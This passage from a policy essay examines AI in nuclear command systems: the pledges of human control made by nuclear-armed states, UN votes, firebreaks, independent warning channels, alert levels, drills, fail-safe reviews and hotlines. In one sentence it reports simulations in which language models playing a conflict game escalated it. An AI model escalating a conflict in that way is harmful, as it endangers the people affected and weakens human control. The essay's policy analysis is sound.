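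Small improvements in finding missiles could make it much more likely that an attacker destroys them all. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability 0.9. The chance that none survives is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If the probability rises to 0.99, the chance is 82 percent. In practice, an attacker that finds a launcher in a satellite image must also track it until a weapon arrives, and must do this for all the launchers at once. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also think that rivals may believe in such a capability before it exists, and a state that fears for its missiles will act on that belief.

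They expect the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to automate. One state's progress in locating its rival's missiles may therefore lead the rival to remove human judgment from its command system. The United States could keep a person in the loop at every step and still face an opponent whose computers respond in seconds, partly because American sensors can help find that opponent's missiles.

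Automation could also make a crisis more stable. Faster processing of sensor data could give officers more time, and more reliable communications would make it less urgent to launch before the lines fail. Schneider adds that AI can maintain a usable picture when some sensors stop working. Officers would then be less likely to mistake a broken radar for a sign of attack. Scharre and Depp mention the Pentagon's use of AI to defend nuclear command networks. This could also help by making attackers less sure that an exploit would work.

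RAND weighed these effects in a 2026 project for the British foreign ministry on the command of non-nuclear forces. It found that resilient, distributed command systems can strengthen deterrence, but judged the current balance of trends "potentially destabilising." Its reasons included dependence on commercial networks, opaque automation and pressure to decide faster. RAND concluded that a state may have an incentive to strike first if it doubts that its command system would survive an attack.

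Simulations provide a little evidence about how threats affect conflict. In games that Payne ran between language models, conflict accelerated when both sides' threats were highly credible, although deterrence is supposed to have the opposite effect.

The hopeful and worrying uses are hard to separate because they rely on much of the same technology. Schneider notes that analysis that improves warning of a nuclear attack may also make it easier to target the other side's launchers. A state could build such a system only to give its officers a few more minutes to question a warning. But its rival would see satellites and computers that can track the rival's own missiles, and would have to decide how long its officers could still wait before acting on a warning.

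## Rules and design measures that keep the power to override

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised human control of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different parts of the command process. Several leave out the warning data and advice that leaders receive before deciding.

### What the governments promised

The broadest commitment to human control in the texts collected by the Arms Control Association dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to the sensors, the analysis and the briefing.

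In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons," but their agreement did not cover anything that comes before that decision. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This requirement covers the steps after the president's order, such as turning keys.

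| Text | Information before the decision | The decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 | No | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | No | People take "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons stay under human control |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
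| Pakistani statement to the UN | No | Yes | No |
| American treaty report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | Not specified | A "decisive role" for people in the whole field | Not specified |

Pakistan also endorsed the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeated the language about informing decisions, so its position is broader than its own statement. India has begun to acknowledge the issue but has promised nothing more. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* quotes India's delegate at the UN, Manish Tewari, as saying in October that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision.

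The American wording changed slightly between administrations. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its May 2026 report to the treaty conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. Read strictly, the first version requires a person at every critical action, while one person at the end of an automated process might satisfy the second. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but the second version would make it easier for an official to justify automating an analyst's job.

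The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission and help it interpret large streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He did not claim that AI judges missile warnings. But AI analysis of such data could easily inform a president's decision, and neither section 1638 nor the agreement with Xi covers that use.

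### How the nuclear powers voted

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to voluntarily inform other states about them. The draft came from Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons.

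The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained.

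Britain and France voted against a resolution whose preamble quotes their own 2022 promise with approval. Unlike the promise, the resolution also asked for published doctrine and reports to other states. These requests may explain the two countries' votes better than any doubt about human control.

The American government also has a broader objection. It voted against a second resolution, on military AI in general, which passed 167 to 5, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. In October 2026, American diplomats argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

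On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, all states without such weapons, called for human control of weapons and named early warning systems among the places where AI could raise the risk. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported.

### What a required approval leaves out

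If a president orders an attack because a display of merged data falsely shows 200 missiles, the order still satisfies every promise that requires only that a human make the decision. Requiring human approval does not ensure that the president has time, independent evidence, an alternative or any inclination to doubt the display.

The language about informing decisions could do more if a government took it to mean that people must see the separate sensor readings. But a government could also claim to comply because an officer reads the computer's summary aloud. Isabelle Williams makes the same point in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organization that works on reducing nuclear risks. She writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend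 on AI-generated assessments or need AI just to keep up.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants governments to build "firebreaks" into their command systems so that the systems cannot take any step toward nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps with warning would have no physical connection to launch equipment. This separation is better than a written promise because it is harder to bypass in a crisis. The proposal would rule out anything like Perimeter's automatic mode.

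A firebreak can weaken deterrence because any device that can block an unauthorized launch might also block an authorized one, which would give an enemy a new target. It also does not prevent a launch based on a false warning that a person believes. The software cannot send a launch command directly to the missiles, but the president can still order a launch because of the software's error.

### Warning channels that share no software

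A sensor feed that bypasses the merging software would do for officers today what the direct feeds did in 1979 and 1980.

Warning channels have to be more separate than they were in 1980. Two warning programs from different companies may have been trained on the same recordings of past launches, so both may misread an event missing from those recordings. They may also run on the same cloud service or receive updates from the same contractor. Engineers would have to trace each channel back to its data and suppliers before they could call it independent.

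AI could also help officers spot errors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the U.S. Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is probably a missile, and removes false tracks. Other programs could detect unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and alert operators that the sensor is faulty. Such a program might well have flagged the random 2s in June 1980 within seconds.

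The same tool could do harm if it misclassified a working radar that detected nothing as broken and hid its reading. It is safer to mark the sensor as doubtful and leave its reading on the screen. Better classification would not have helped in 1995 either, because Russian radars measured the Norwegian rocket correctly and only its purpose was in doubt. Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat.

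Independent channels cost more, and requiring them to agree can cause officers to miss attacks. Suppose each of two independent channels detects 95 percent of real attacks (an invented figure). If either channel can raise the alarm, officers learn of 99.75 percent of attacks but also get the false alarms of both. If both must agree, officers learn of only about 90 percent. An enemy who knew that both had to agree could try to blind one channel so that the defender couldn't confirm an attack.

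That objection is serious for a state that has to launch before the warheads land, but much less so for one that can wait, because explosions will confirm the attack even if a radar cannot. Separate channels therefore work best if the state also changes its alert posture so that it can wait.

### More time before anyone must decide

In 2025 the General Assembly called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons at "the lowest possible alert levels," in a resolution that also covered many other subjects. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records the vote as 147 to 5 with 26 abstentions. India has proposed its own resolution against hair-trigger alert since 1998.

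A state can lower its alert level physically, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles, as China long did. Nobody can then launch within minutes, whatever a computer shows. This becomes dangerous if a crisis begins and both sides want their missiles back on alert. If one side needs 12 hours and the other 24, the faster side could attack during the 12 hours before its rival is ready, so the slower side has reason to start early. Trucks carrying warheads to silos would also look like preparation for an attack, which can set off a series of alerts.

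The measure is also hard to verify. Inspectors could probably confirm that a warhead is in a storage building, but only if a government let them into some of its most secret sites. Few governments would agree to that when relations are bad, which is when the measure would be most valuable.

The other approach is to change the plan while keeping the missiles ready to launch. A president could instruct the staff to respond to a warning alone with protective measures and further checks, and to hold retaliation until warheads explode. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) makes moving away from prompt retaliation one of its main recommendations. The instruction is useful even if rivals can't verify it, because it gives the state's own officers extra minutes. It also avoids a race to restore the old posture, because the missiles remain ready throughout.

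The drawback is that some silo missiles may be lost in a real attack. An enemy who believed in the new policy might also find a first strike a little more attractive. Under the decision rule for launching, both drawbacks are small for a state whose submarines and communications would survive, and large for one that depends on silos. The change would therefore be easier for the United States than for Russia, and a treaty that required it of both would be unequal. The most useful preparation might be spending on communications, so that a cautious president could wait without worrying that a later order would fail to get out.

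A new instruction can also fail inside the organization, as Blair says President Obama's did. To make the change, a president would have to rewrite the checklists and exercises, and then take part in the exercises.

### Waiting as a prepared option

Planners could prepare an option to wait in as much detail as the attack options, so that a leader who rejects every attack doesn't have to devise an alternative. The option would specify which sensor will report next and at what minute, which aircraft and command posts to move, whom to call in the rival's capital, and who could order retaliation if the leader died in the meantime. It would appear on the same page as the attacks, with its expected losses next to theirs.

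Making the option to wait prominent would cost very little money. American officials have long maintained that launch on warning is only an option, so an enemy must already assume that the president might wait. Deterrence should therefore not be much weaker if an enemy learned of the change. The harder problem is that the option requires honest estimates of how many missiles and communications links would survive, and the planners who supply those estimates may believe in striking quickly.

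Kimball worries about algorithms writing menus of responses under pressure, and proposes that states should not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones during a war. A complete ban would slow the planning of new, smaller attacks. Nixon and Kissinger needed seven years to get smaller options into the plan, and a president who rejected all the prepared attacks might want a much smaller one within the hour. Software could calculate the flight paths and expected damage faster than a staff could. The case for a ban is much stronger where a program ranks the options or decides which ones the president sees, because the president cannot easily notice what is missing. A rule could permit these calculations and forbid the ranking, but the two may be hard to separate in practice, since a program that calculates expected damage has almost produced a ranking already.

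### Practice with false alarms

Explaining automation bias to people reduced their wrong responses in the laboratory by about a third, which is useful but not nearly enough. Early-warning crews could also practice with convincing false alarms, including some in which two displays show the same false attack because of a shared fault.

If nine drills in ten simulate false alarms, an officer who always answers "false" is right 90 percent of the time without looking at any sensor, but he would be a poor judge of a real attack. If about half the drills simulated real attacks, he would have to use the evidence, and examiners could score both the attacks he dismissed and the false alarms he believed. They should also record how long he took and which displays he opened.

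Leaders need to practice recognizing false alarms at least as much as duty officers do. If every exercise ends in a launch, everyone learns to expect the procedure to end that way. In some exercises, the president should ask for the radar reading, learn that radar shows no missiles, and decide not to launch.

Putting realistic false attacks into a nuclear command system is dangerous, as incidents involving NORAD's test data showed in 1979 and 1980. Crews would have to train on separate equipment, which costs money and never quite matches the live system. They would also know that it is a drill. No one has found a safe way to prevent that, and an unannounced test on the live system would be far too risky.

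### Fail-safe reviews

All these measures can weaken over time, for example when a contractor merges two data feeds, a budget cut removes an analyst, or the officer who understood the old display retires. Fail-safe reviews are meant to catch such changes. NTI defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations that aim to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

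In September 2026 it called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that take account of AI. Williams argues that older reviews rested on assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before they use it. She adds that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need expertise in both fields, as well as access to programs that nobody regards as nuclear, such as those that sort intelligence.

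Reviewers could begin with fairly simple tests of the power to override. They could feed a false attack into a copy of the system and see whether any display still shows evidence against it. They could disconnect the merging software and time how long the staff take to assess a warning without it. They could also count how often analysts rejected the software's conclusions over the past year and how many of those rejections were right.

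A state can carry out such a review without a treaty or trust in other states, which makes it the easiest of the measures to start. But AI changes faster than reviewers work. If a supplier updates a model every month and the review takes place every five years, the reviewers examine one version in 60. To keep up, they would have to require a new test for every important update, and the military would object, with some reason, that this also delays fixes to security flaws.

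Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from a review, because a public list of weak points would help an attacker. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits, and suggests a standing group of government experts to receive the reports. Governments could describe their methods to this group without revealing their faults, but a rival would still have to trust what they said about the results. Britain and France declined to support even voluntary reporting in the 2025 resolution.

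### Hotlines and protected command networks

A review covers one country, but addressing the loop of alerts between two countries requires measures by both. In September 2026, two scholars in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals for such measures. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, summarizes the proposals.

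Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that the two governments ban AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

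Jiang illustrates the use of the hotline with a defensive program that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. With a hotline, the government running the program could explain that its system had acted without authority, or that it was still investigating.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer a hotline call. Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer." A hotline with that delay would still be useful after an accident at sea, but not during a missile warning. The two governments could partly solve this by agreeing in advance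 that duty officers may send a few fixed messages, such as "we are investigating," without asking their superiors.

Even a prompt answer proves little by itself, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The other side will believe the answer more readily if the government sending it also accepts a military disadvantage, for example by shutting down the program or visibly lowering an alert.

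Rules against autonomous cyberattacks leave a larger gap, because they don't cover attacks that people choose to make. In the war game that Schneider and colleagues ran, most of the teams that held a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command chose to use it in the second scenario. A ban on all attacks on nuclear command would address this danger, but it would require much more restraint. Many American sensors and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so China would have to spare targets that matter in a conventional war. China could not be sure which targets these were unless the United States told it, and neither side could inspect the other's cyber weapons to determine their purpose.

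Neither government has publicly endorsed the two scholars' proposals. In October, Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, cited a September proposal for an American and Chinese alert system as a sign of movement. The system would cover AI problems that threaten national security. Geiss also said all five recognized nuclear powers had helped pay for the institute's new center on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). The two governments could start on nuclear command by including it in the alert system.

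### Promises that someone could check

In December 2024, Russia told the UN that it regards human control over weapons that use AI as an important limit, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control," "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

The objection is partly right, though it is convenient for a state that does not want to be bound, and Russia's own phrase about a "decisive role" for people is no clearer. Jiang, who wants an agreement, also asks for a shared definition, since two countries could otherwise use the same words to justify very different amounts of automation. For example, an American officer who reads out a computer's assessment and a Russian officer who turns a key when a light comes on are both exercising human control in some sense.

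Governments could answer Russia with commitments that an auditor could check without a theory of meaningful control. Participants in a warning conference would see readings from at least two sensors, each processed by a different program. No plan would require the president to decide before the second reading arrives. Every list of options would include waiting. Someone with the authority to reject the software's assessment would always be on duty, and would have practiced rejecting one within the past six months.

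Specific promises also reveal more to an enemy. A government that published the minimum time its president will wait would show it how long the missiles will stay in their silos. The government could give the figure only to its own inspectors, but other governments would then be unable to check whether it kept the promise.
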